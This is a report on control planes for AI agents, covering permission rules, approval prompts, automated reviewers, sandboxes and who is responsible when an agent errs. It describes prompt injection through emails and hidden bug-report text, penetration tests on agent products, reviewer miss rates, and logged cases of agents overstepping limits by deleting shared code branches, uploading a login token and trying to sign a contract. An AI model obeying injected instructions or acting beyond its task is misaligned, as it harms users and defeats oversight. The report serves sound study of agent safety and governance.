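# Responsibility for AI Agent Control Planes and Their Legibility to Users

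## What an agent control plane is and who has a hand in it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model calls tools (email, files, payments, code) to carry out a task with some autonomy. Its control plane is the part that decides what the agent may do, enforces those decisions and records them. The rest of the system does the work, such as sending a message, editing a file or moving money. When an assistant pauses to ask whether it may send an email, the control plane caused the pause.

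Several parties build the control plane. A model developer trains the model. An agent developer, sometimes the same company, builds a product around it. A deployer uses the product in its own operations or services, and tool providers run the services that the agent calls, such as a mail host or a bookkeeping system. The end user gives the agent its task. Each party sets some of the limits. No industry-wide rule makes any of them responsible for the whole control plane or specifies what they must tell the user about it.

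### From telephone networks to agents

Engineers borrowed the term "control plane" from computer networking. In a network, as Feamster, Rexford and Zegura explain in *The Road to SDN*, the control plane decides how to handle traffic and the data plane forwards it accordingly. Early telephone networks separated the two, which simplified management and made new services easier to introduce. Conventional internet routers combined them in one device, and operators found it very hard to trace configuration faults or predict where traffic would go. Between about 2001 and 2007, researchers and network operators worked to separate them. Vendors had by then moved forwarding into hardware to keep up with faster links, and an ordinary server often had much more memory and processing power than a router's control processor, so the control plane could run on a separate machine.

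Software-defined networking grew out of this work. In their account, its two defining features are that it separates control from forwarding and that it gathers control in one program that directs many switches. The program does this through simple rules. A switch that supports OpenFlow, a prominent interface of this kind, holds a table of rules, each of which selects some of the traffic and applies an action to it, such as forwarding or dropping it. Similarly, an agent's permission rule selects a kind of action and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

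The analogy has a weak spot, because a switch never suggests anything and a model does so constantly. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, therefore describe the relation as one of proposal and decision: the agent proposes an action, and a control plane outside the agent decides whether it runs. Their design assumes that the agent holds no keys to its tools. A gateway attaches the credentials after approval, so an action that bypasses the check has nothing to run with. They write the decision as a condition on each request x:

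Execute(x) ⟺ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

A holds if the credential is genuine, P if the request satisfies the policy rules, and V if the machine that would carry out the action can show that it runs the expected code. R is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score that still passes. Signs of manipulation in the request or in text the agent has retrieved carry the largest weight in the score, 35 per cent. Ali and colleagues call the weights and the threshold policy parameters, not probabilities, so somebody has to choose them.

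Other authors draw the boundary elsewhere. In *Brain API* (2026), the control plane also draws up the plan, and the data plane only executes it. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* puts the whole of each agent in the data plane. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) uses "reasoning plane" for the part where the model plans, which it treats as untrusted in matters of policy, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for the single point that decides on authority. The definition at the head of this section is closest to the one in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), whose governance control plane "decides, enforces and records". Marketing has also blurred the term. In *The Control Plane for AI Agents*, Fiddler AI, itself a vendor, calls it a catch-all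 that every vendor bends to fit what it already sells.

### One product or a whole estate of agents

The term "agent control plane" is used loosely for two different things. One is the permission system inside a single agent product, such as the rules, prompts and barriers that govern what a coding agent may do on a programmer's machine. The other is an oversight layer that an enterprise places over all its agents, whoever made them.

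The research firm Forrester uses "agent control plane" to mean the layer that oversees agents. In December 2025, Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* divided the technology into three planes. The build plane contains the platforms on which developers create agents, including model access, frameworks and tool integrations. The orchestration plane contains the software that fits agents into business processes and routes work between them. The control plane keeps an inventory of agents from every vendor, applies common policies to them, monitors them and records interventions for auditors. Forrester places it outside the other two planes, arguing that a company cannot rely on an agent's own platform to police the agent. Forrester acknowledges that vendors often operate in more than one plane, and that the control planes available at the time were early, uneven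 and largely tied to one vendor's products.

Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 in November of that year under the slogan "the control plane for AI agents". The product combines a registry of an organisation's agents, a unique ID for each agent, limits on what each can access, and a way for administrators to quarantine unsanctioned agents. Microsoft (2026) had made it generally available by May 2026.

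The two uses of "control plane" correspond roughly to the two features of software-defined networking. A permission system separates deciding on an action from carrying it out, and an oversight layer makes the decisions for many agents in one place. This report uses the term for both because one action may have to pass through both, and the parties disagree about which should be relied on more.

### Clearing an inbox and paying an invoice

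Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also sells an office agent called Claude Cowork. Suppose that a firm of twelve people subscribes to its Team plan and connects it to Gmail and to the bookkeeping service QuickBooks. One morning the office manager types, "Clear my inbox and pay the electrician's invoice." The companies document the controls used in this example.

Cowork reaches outside services through connectors, and Anthropic's course for administrators describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the open standard behind them. MCP gives agents a common way to find and call tools. The operator of a service sets up an MCP server, which lists the available actions and performs them on request. Google documents MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which an agent can use to search mail or create a draft with the same permissions as the user. IBM distinguishes MCP from a control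 plane because MCP structures how tools and data reach a model during one interaction, while a control plane governs how agents operate across a whole system.

The first relevant part of the control plane is agent identity, which determines whose authority the agent acts on. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* defines an agent identity as a principal with scoped authority and a defined lifecycle. In effect, the agent has its own account, with its own limits, which somebody opens and closes. Microsoft's agent IDs follow that pattern. In the Gmail connector, the agent instead uses the office manager's account and can open exactly what she can. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* says that when a user makes a request in a team channel, Claude records its actions under the user's name. Using her account means the firm does not need a second set of permissions, but an entry under her name does not by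 itself show whether she or the agent acted.

Google adds its own limit when she connects Gmail. She signs in on a consent screen that lists the "scopes", or named levels of access, that the software requests. Only the widest scope allows immediate, permanent deletion; a narrower one lets software read, write and send mail. The connector's public listing, Anthropic's *Gmail*, includes an action for moving a message to the trash but none for permanently deleting it, so she can recover an important message if the agent removes it. The listing also includes an action for creating a filter, which would keep sorting her mail long after the task ended. Creating a filter she hadn't asked for would be overreach, an action outside the task. Anthropic notes on the listing that it does not control which tools connector developers make available.

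A permission rule is a standing instruction to allow, ask about or refuse a kind of action. Administrators can set each of a connector's write and delete tools to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". Before the office manager can use a connector, the owner of the firm's account must enable it for the organisation and give her group access, and she must connect her own account. For some connectors, her employer can make that connection for her through the system that manages staff logins, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Rules from different layers can conflict. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that refuses an action applies in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

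When a rule leads to "ask", the agent shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action while the agent runs. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude shows a prompt by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Cowork, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, members approve tools that write to a connected service task by task, and the option "Allow for all tasks" stays greyed out until an owner enables it. Tools that only read don't need this approval if the connector's developer has labelled them read-only. Most developers of custom connectors have not done so, and their users must approve even a harmless search. The number of prompts the office manager gets therefore depends on whether a third party has labelled the tools.

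The invoice, which arrived as a PDF, is a harder case. The Gmail connector can detect the attachment but cannot open it, so she has to save the file to Google Drive, where the Drive connector can read it. Anthropic lists the Gmail connector's limit as a current limitation, not a safeguard, though for now it works as one. A future release could remove it without anyone deciding to loosen a control.

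Once it has the amount, the agent can start the bill-paying workflow that Anthropic's *Small Business* describes. Every workflow there begins in approval mode, so Claude prepares the payment but sends no money until the user approves it. Later she may let the workflow run on its own schedule. How well her approval protects her depends on what it covers. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* set a strict standard, under which an approval covers one exact effect and never a goal. In the slides' sample code, an approval expires after fifteen minutes, works only once, and becomes invalid if any detail has changed since the person looked. By that standard, she could not simply approve "pay the electrician". She would have to approve a specific sum, payee and account number, and if the account number changed, the agent would have to ask again.

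An automated reviewer is a model that allows or refuses actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks actions and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode was first the default on individual and Team plans and is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and editor sessions on every plan, although Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety". Cowork's version is labelled "Automatically approve", and an owner can disable it, which removes it from the menu. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the equivalent for its coding agent Codex, changes who reviews a request and leaves every other limit in place. Its reviewer follows a default policy that OpenAI publishes with the product's code. A company can replace one section of that policy, and individual users can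 write their own, but the company's version takes precedence.

All of these parts determine whether an action may go ahead, whereas a sandbox restricts what the agent's code can reach once it is running. OpenAI draws this distinction for Codex, where the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do and the approval policy determines when it must ask. Local Cowork sessions run code in an isolated virtual machine on the user's computer. This isolation does almost nothing for the inbox and the invoice, because the messages and the money are on other companies' servers and the agent reaches them through connectors. An organisation's limits on Cowork's network access do not apply to MCP connectors either. More generally, an operating system cannot tell the electrician's bank account from a thief's, just as it "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one" in the UT Austin slides' example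 of a grading program.

The activity log should show afterwards what happened. Owners can stream Cowork's tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their own monitoring software, though a firm of twelve may well have none. The office manager then has the conversation, while Google and QuickBooks each have whatever they record themselves. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes records split in the same way inside large companies, where one action can set off four separate policy decisions, at the firewall, the login system, the device check and the data-classification gate. Each leaves its own record, none of which covers the agent's whole plan, and all four checkpoints may approve an action that exceeds the agent's authority. In the small firm, Gmail can show that somebody opened a message and QuickBooks that somebody paid a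 bill, but neither shows that the message led to the payment. Common standards for such records do not yet solve this problem. They capture what happened inside an agent's run but, according to Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, not which business policy applied to it.

The last part of the control plane is the stop mechanism. The owner can switch Cowork off for the whole firm. Smaller changes may take longer to have an effect. New network limits, for example, apply only to sessions that start after the change, so an agent already at work continues under the old ones. Large organisations also have trouble stopping agents that run on other companies' clouds. When Agent 365 became generally available, it could not yet start, stop or delete agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Microsoft's text in WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available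 expands capabilities and integrations*. Stopping an agent also does not reverse an email or a payment it has already sent, or remove a mail filter it has created. For the invoice, the final chance to stop the payment may lie with the tool provider, since the stages in Fortune's *QuickBooks Bill Pay* include one for approving the bill and another for approving the payment.

One limit lies in the model, outside all these parts. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Anthropic says its defences against this include model training and content classifiers. An inbox is full of text written by strangers, and Anthropic says the risk is "non-zero".

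### Who set which limit

The table lists each limit on that morning's task and the party behind it. Anthropic is both the model developer and the agent developer, but with another vendor's agent these roles might belong to two companies.

| Limit | Who set it | What the office manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to instructions hidden in an email | Model developer, through training | No setting or list that she could check |
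| Trash allowed, permanent deletion unavailable | The connector's developer chose the actions; Google, as tool provider, defined the levels of access | The public list of actions; Google's consent screen at sign-in |
| No reading of Gmail attachments | The connector's developer | A line on a help page |
| Which connectors her group may use | Deployer | A connector is there or it is missing |
| Which messages and accounts are within reach | Tool provider, through the permissions on her account; she chooses whether to connect it | Her own access in Gmail and QuickBooks |
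| Approval before sending or deleting | Agent developer set the default; deployer decides whether members may waive it | The prompt, and a greyed-out option |
| Use of the automated reviewer | Agent developer built it; deployer permits it; user selects it | The current mode, but no menu entry if the owner has withdrawn it |
| Isolation of the agent's code | Agent developer; deployer sets network limits | Very little |
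| Approval stages for bills and payments | Tool provider built them; the firm decides how to use them | The stage of each bill in QuickBooks |

Some of these are product-level policy, which is the same for everyone who uses the product, such as the missing command for permanent deletion. Others are user-level policy, which each person sets for herself, such as the choice of mode. The employer controls a level between these two, and the office manager has the least information about it. She can infer from a greyed-out option that a choice exists and that somebody has disabled it, but nothing shows her that a mode has been removed from the menu.

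Several rows also name more than one party. The prompt before sending an email exists because Anthropic made it the default and the firm's owner has not let staff waive it. It protects the firm only if the office manager reads it. No single party automatically gets the credit for that limit or the blame if it fails.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the invoice was forged and listed a thief's account number. The agent prepared the payment, the office manager approved it, and the money is gone. People who ask who was responsible may mean any of three things.

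They may mean whoever designed the control. Anthropic decided what the approval prompt displays, and Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, designed its own approval stages. The deployer can also be the designer. The UT Austin slides warn programmers that when their own software calls an outside service directly, no agent product will ask for approval, so there is an approval step only if they build one. A firm that wrote its own bill-paying script would therefore have designed its own control plane, perhaps without realizing it.

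They may mean whoever operated the control. The owner chose the connectors and the modes, and the office manager answered the prompt. Operating a control well takes attention and some understanding of it, and neither of them necessarily had a say in how hard it would be to understand.

Or they may mean whoever is legally accountable and must bear the loss, compensate someone or face a regulator. That depends on contracts, payment rules and courts, and it need not be the party responsible in the other two senses. The firm could lose money over a prompt that it neither designed nor could change.

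Much disagreement about agents arises because people switch between these meanings of responsibility. "The developer should be responsible" can mean that the developer should set better defaults or that it should pay damages, and an argument for the first may not support the second. Similarly, an employer can agree to configure an agent without accepting liability for a defect in it.

### What the user can tell

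Legibility is how well a user can tell what the agent is allowed to do, who set those limits, and what the agent did. The definition focuses on the user because a control plane can be well documented for administrators but opaque to the person whose mailbox the agent is sorting.

The office manager can learn a fair amount about what the agent may do if she looks for it. The directory lists two dozen Gmail actions, the consent screen describes the access, and she can see the current mode. But the information is spread across several companies' pages, and she would have to combine it herself to learn that the agent can create a filter but cannot open an attachment. She can learn much less about who set the limits, as the table suggests, because most of them appear as product features with no indication of who chose them.

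She has the agent's account of what it did that morning and the means to check it. The UT Austin slides state that "the agent's own report is not evidence." They call for a receipt that records the approval and the observed effect, which should then be compared with the outside world. For her, that means checking the sent folder, the trash and the list of filters, and comparing the account number on the payment with one the electrician gave her by some means other than email.

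## The case for making the agent's developer responsible

The case for making the developer responsible rests on scale. An agent developer that stops its agent from creating mail filters nobody asked for protects every mailbox connected to the product, while the office manager who checks her filters after every task protects only one. A single company can often prevent a failure for far less than its customers would spend guarding against it individually.

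### The cheapest preventer

Economists who study law have a general principle for such cases: responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". A precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp is worth taking when

c < Δp × L

If several parties could achieve the same reduction, the one with the smallest c should take the precaution. Making that party pay for losses gives it a reason to do so. If another party has to pay instead, achieving the same reduction costs more, or is impossible if that party cannot prevent the harm.

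*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached the user. If a person needs ten seconds to read a request, 720 requests take two hours. OpenAI builds the reviewer once, and every user of the feature saves most of that time.

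The developer also knows more about how the agent fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic concluded that the agent in these cases was trying to help but went further than the user wanted, and it tuned the automated reviewer to catch that behaviour. A deployer sees only the incidents in its own organisation, and a user may see one a year and not recognise it as part of a pattern.

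The developer also influences users through defaults, which govern everyone who never opens the settings. But people do change a default that slows them down. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the product to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users pre-approved every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Each of these users chose to weaken a control, but when so many make the same choice, the control is probably badly designed, and only the developer can both see the pattern and redesign the control.

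When the developer repairs a fault, every user gets the repair. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened its reviewer, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. It also missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught, and these new misses affected every user too. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

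The developer is not always the party that can prevent a harm most easily. The office manager could have caught the forged invoice with a few minutes' phone call to the electrician, whereas Anthropic has no list of electricians' account numbers. Anthropic could easily make the approval prompt show the account number prominently. But if Anthropic had to cover every loss regardless, the firm would have less reason to make the phone call. The principle therefore supports holding the developer responsible for harms that an inexpensive change to the product would have prevented, rather than for whatever the agent does.

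### How Claude Code and Codex combine their controls

Both leading coding agents use permission rules, a sandbox and an automated reviewer, but they rely on them in different proportions.

Anthropic documents the fixed order of checks that Claude Code applies to each action in auto mode. Permission rules come first, and a matching rule usually decides the outcome. Claude Code then approves read-only actions and edits in the agent's working folder, except edits to protected files such as the agent's own configuration. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer. By default, the reviewer blocks dozens of kinds of actions, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and merging code that no human has approved. If it refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and these limits can't be changed.

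Anthropic's engineers also limited the reviewer to the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. They withheld the agent's explanations because these might sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might have planted instructions there. A separate program scans those files and pages before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

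Codex relies first on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own computer starts with network access off and can write only to the current workspace. Inside those limits it runs commands without review. It needs approval to go outside them, and in the May 2026 version of the documentation, approval requests go to the user unless someone has assigned them to the automated reviewer. The reviewer refuses actions it rates as critical risks and allows a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

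Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which is independent of auto mode and can run alongside it. But its reviewer judges a wider range of actions than the one in Codex, so Claude Code depends more on the reviewer's judgment, while Codex depends more on where the sandbox boundary lies. OpenAI advises customers who get too many review requests to adjust the boundary first rather than teach the reviewer to approve more. The drawback is that Codex's reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there or write a request that looks harmless.

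### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies publish error rates. OpenAI gives the share of dangerous actions its reviewer caught, and the table shows this as the share missed.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach, mostly from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, after repairs | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% |
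| Codex | Generated cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex | Generated prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. When Trębacz and colleagues added prompt injections that delete or tamper with data, the share missed rose from 0.7 to 9.8 per cent, though they consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. Only the first row of the table uses real overreach, and with 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. False alarms are rare by comparison. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff.

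In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers understood this fault, but when they tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, they found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. If a developer is responsible for a fault it cannot repair, its duty is to warn users or to have a person check the most dangerous actions.

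Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference favours the reviewer, but people chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

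### What other developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their agents than most developers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. It selected them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could act with little supervision and that customers could set up without engineering skills. Each product also had to have a large audience, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety initiatives. Twelve of the 30 are chat products with tools, five are browser agents, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build and run agents.

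Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, without testing the agents. At least one other annotator checked every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four agents.

Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. The annotators found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by third parties. Only four had a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Two-thirds of the business platforms' safety entries were empty, the largest share of any group. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

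An empty entry means only that the annotators found nothing. The developer may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. For a customer the effect is much the same, because a firm choosing between two agents cannot compare unpublished results. If developers know most about how their agents fail and tell nobody, their customers can hardly take over preventing those failures.

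The index also shows that "the developer" is often more than one company. Nearly all the agents outside China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a company that builds an agent on another company's model cannot retrain that model. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce offer optional protections and leave customers to switch them on. Staufer and colleagues warn that no single company in such a chain bears clear responsibility. A supporter of developer responsibility can answer that the agent developer chose the model, signed the contract with its supplier and decided which tools to attach, while the end user did none of these things.

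### Security left to prompts and users

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research write in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that developers often delegate security to models "via ambiguous prompts" or to end users "who cannot fully assess the risks". They base this criticism on two penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses, that they carried out on proprietary agents in 2025.

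One product was an assistant that reads bug reports and proposes fixes. The owner of a software project starts it by tagging a report. The assistant's developers told the testers that a user who adds the tag is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers then showed that an attacker could place instructions in a report that the agent would read but the owner would not see on the screen, so an owner who added the tag was in effect consenting to hidden text. The testers also broke into the system that hosted the assistant and found it poorly isolated from other internal resources, a fault that no project owner could have noticed or fixed.

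The other product was a platform for building agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. But some of the weaknesses were in the platform itself, where data from one session could remain readable in another. Customers could therefore have been exposed even if their own agents were designed without flaws.

Two products are too few to support the word "often", although the index's finding about business platforms is consistent with it. Eykholt and colleagues also think agents have become too complicated for typical developers as well as typical users. They want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call. Their view qualifies the claim that developers know how their agents fail, but the developer would still have to install the sandbox.

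### Who must shield the user

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) also concludes that the developer is responsible, but from a different starting point. He uses Promise Theory, an account of cooperation between independent actors that was originally developed to model autonomous software. Its basic rule is that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else. From this he derives a "Downstream Principle", which holds that whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision.

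In an agent, the model returns text that recommends an action, and the software around the model, which Burgess calls a wrapper, determines whether the action is taken. Because the wrapper can reject any recommendation, Burgess gives it "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm" and the task of cleaning up any damage to third parties. The wrapper carries out its designer's intentions, so this places the duty largely on the agent developer. However, Burgess also refers to the agent's "owner", which could equally mean a firm that runs an agent it bought.

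The same reasoning can also make the user responsible, since the user is furthest downstream. Burgess gives end users the final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain of services. He adds that terms and conditions transfer responsibility for the safe use of tools to the user and leave the provider responsible only for serious bugs. He acknowledges that people often accept such terms once, without paying full attention, and forget them. Claude Code makes this transfer more visible. The first time a user starts an interactive session that skips permission checks, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does without those checks.

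Burgess's paper is about causes and cites no statute or court ruling, so it doesn't establish who would have to pay. On economic grounds, the dialog is easier to defend than the terms of service. It appears when a user is about to remove a protection, and the user can avoid the risk by declining. An office manager who accepts standard terms gains no new way to inspect or repair the agent. If the terms also make her bear the loss, the developer has less reason to prevent it.

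### Changing the controls from a distance

An agent developer can keep changing the product's limits on a customer's computer, whereas a ladder maker loses control of a ladder once it is sold. This continuing control strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible, and users may not notice that the developer has it.

Auto mode, for example, began as a research preview that users had to turn on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, except for organisations that use its settings for American health privacy law, which still start in manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, a notice appears once in a terminal, at the top of the first session that the new default starts in auto mode. In the VS Code editor, the notice stays on the opening screen until the user dismisses it. Users who had chosen another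 mode may be asked once whether to switch, and they keep their setting if they decline. When the default spread to most of Anthropic's other apps in October, the company said it would email Enterprise customers' administrators before changing their default.

Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in manual mode. It has also been moving the review of actions to its servers for a growing range of sessions. A status command shows whether a session uses the server's review, and another command prints the current lists of blocked and allowed actions. These commands are useful to programmers who know they exist, but someone who missed the notice could work for months without realising that a model had replaced a person in approving the agent's actions.

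In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included Claude Code's source code in a routine update, which revealed more about what a developer can hold in reserve. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the code contained dozens of feature flags, or switches, for capabilities that appeared finished but had not been released. One was an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Software companies commonly ship unfinished features this way, and the flags are no evidence that Anthropic secretly loosened a control. But a user who had studied every visible setting would not have known about the background assistant.

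OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, so outsiders can follow each change to the wording. That doesn't help the office manager directly, but a journalist or a competitor might read the changes on her behalf.

### One default for every customer

Critics of developer responsibility object that a company cannot write one set of rules for a hospital, a bank and a student's weekend project. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) offers evidence for this objection. It examines security rules that programmers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code reads, and measures how many match a control built into the product. By the study's strict standard, 4.4 per cent do. An automated count had put the share at 16.6 per cent, but only about a third of its matches proved correct when compared with 180 rules that two people had labelled independently.

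A permission rule matches a command, a file path or a web address, but many of the written rules depend on something else. "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and other rules depend on what an action means or on the state of the system at that moment.

The automated reviewer closes part of this gap. It reads CLAUDE.md, and if a user types "don't push", it blocks attempts to send code to the shared server. Anthropic warns that such an instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a permission rule for users who need "a hard guarantee". But permission rules could not provide that guarantee for the great majority of the rules in the study.

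The objection does show that some facts have to come from the customer. By default, Claude Code's reviewer trusts little beyond the project it is working on. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can list the other code repositories, storage and domains it trusts and override the default rules. Anthropic could not compile that list for each customer, but a customer's own engineers could write it in an afternoon. The developer still decides which facts a customer can specify and what happens if it specifies none, and a cautious default matters most for firms that never fill in the list.

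### Developers as judges of their own controls

A developer also has a commercial interest in finding that its controls work. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Anthropic benefits from this extra use, and it also built the reviewer, designed most of the tests and decided when the results were good enough to change the default.

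This interest could affect which comparisons a developer presents. In its engineering article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. The August announcement compares the reviewer with typical users, whom it easily outperformed in a trial with paid testers. Both comparisons are fair, but the new default also applies to careful users who never set a preference, and for them the relevant comparison is with careful manual approval.

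Anthropic has reduced the problem by hiring outsiders. Besides Apollo Research, it commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. Anthropic still paid for the comparison and published it in the announcement of its own product change. It noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the result.

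An outside experiment found that auto mode's reviewer missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81 per cent, according to a secondary account, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* This is much worse than Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, but the experimenters deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which made their cases harder than Anthropic's. The two figures are compatible, but they would give customers very different ideas of the product, and at present the developer usually decides which one customers see.

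This is a reason to take the testing away from developers, or at least to have others repeat it. It is a weaker reason to take away their responsibility for the design, since only they can change the reviewer. Outside testing is still rare. Staufer and colleagues found it documented for three of the 30 agents they studied. Making developers pay for the dangerous actions that their reviewers miss would give them a stronger motive to reduce the number of misses, but it could also make them less willing to publish that number.

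## The case for making the deploying organisation responsible

A developer could test its agent thoroughly, publish every result and still not know which actions a particular customer would object to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The company's rules may permit the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, a job the company never gave the agent. OpenAI can't know who may sign contracts at each of its customers, but the customer can look it up.

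The deployer also decides which mailboxes, accounts and records an agent can reach, and it knows whose they are. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a model provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting, so some risk management has to happen in that setting. If the party that can most easily prevent a harm should answer for it, the deployer should answer for harms that depend on these details of the deployment.

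OpenAI concludes that the person or organisation that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This suits OpenAI, which sells agents to deployers. But Bain, a consultancy that advises companies that buy agents, also wants every action to be traceable to the person who authorised it, and holds that person accountable for what the agent does.

### Oversight outside the platforms

Companies often run agents from several vendors, and some failures are visible only to someone who can see all of the agents. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a hypothetical company that limits itself to one message per customer per day. Five agents, each handling one product line, contact the same customer on the same day. Each agent has kept to the limit, but the customer has received five messages. If each agent came from a different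 developer, none of those developers could have noticed the problem.

Forrester argues from such cases that oversight must sit outside the platforms on which companies build and run agents. A platform's controls do not reach beyond it, while agents increasingly work across several platforms. Those controls may also fail when the platform does. Forrester therefore wants "out-of-band" management, a term from networking for a separate way into a machine that still works when its normal connection is down. The deployer could then still monitor agents, apply policy and intervene even if an agent behaved unpredictably. Only the deployer can install such a layer, because no one else has a relationship with every vendor involved.

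Deployers are in a position to see all their agents, but they don't necessarily do so. Dunlap (2026), in *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, describes companies struggling with hundreds or thousands of agents. Most of these companies can't tell which agents they have, what the agents are for or what the agents may do.

### What Airbnb and JPMorgan have in common with agent deployers

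Forrester supports its argument with examples of two companies that already separate oversight from operation. At Airbnb, it writes, independent guardrails automatically halt an experiment when its metrics drift too far. At JPMorgan, a function independent of the product teams validates and monitors AI models.

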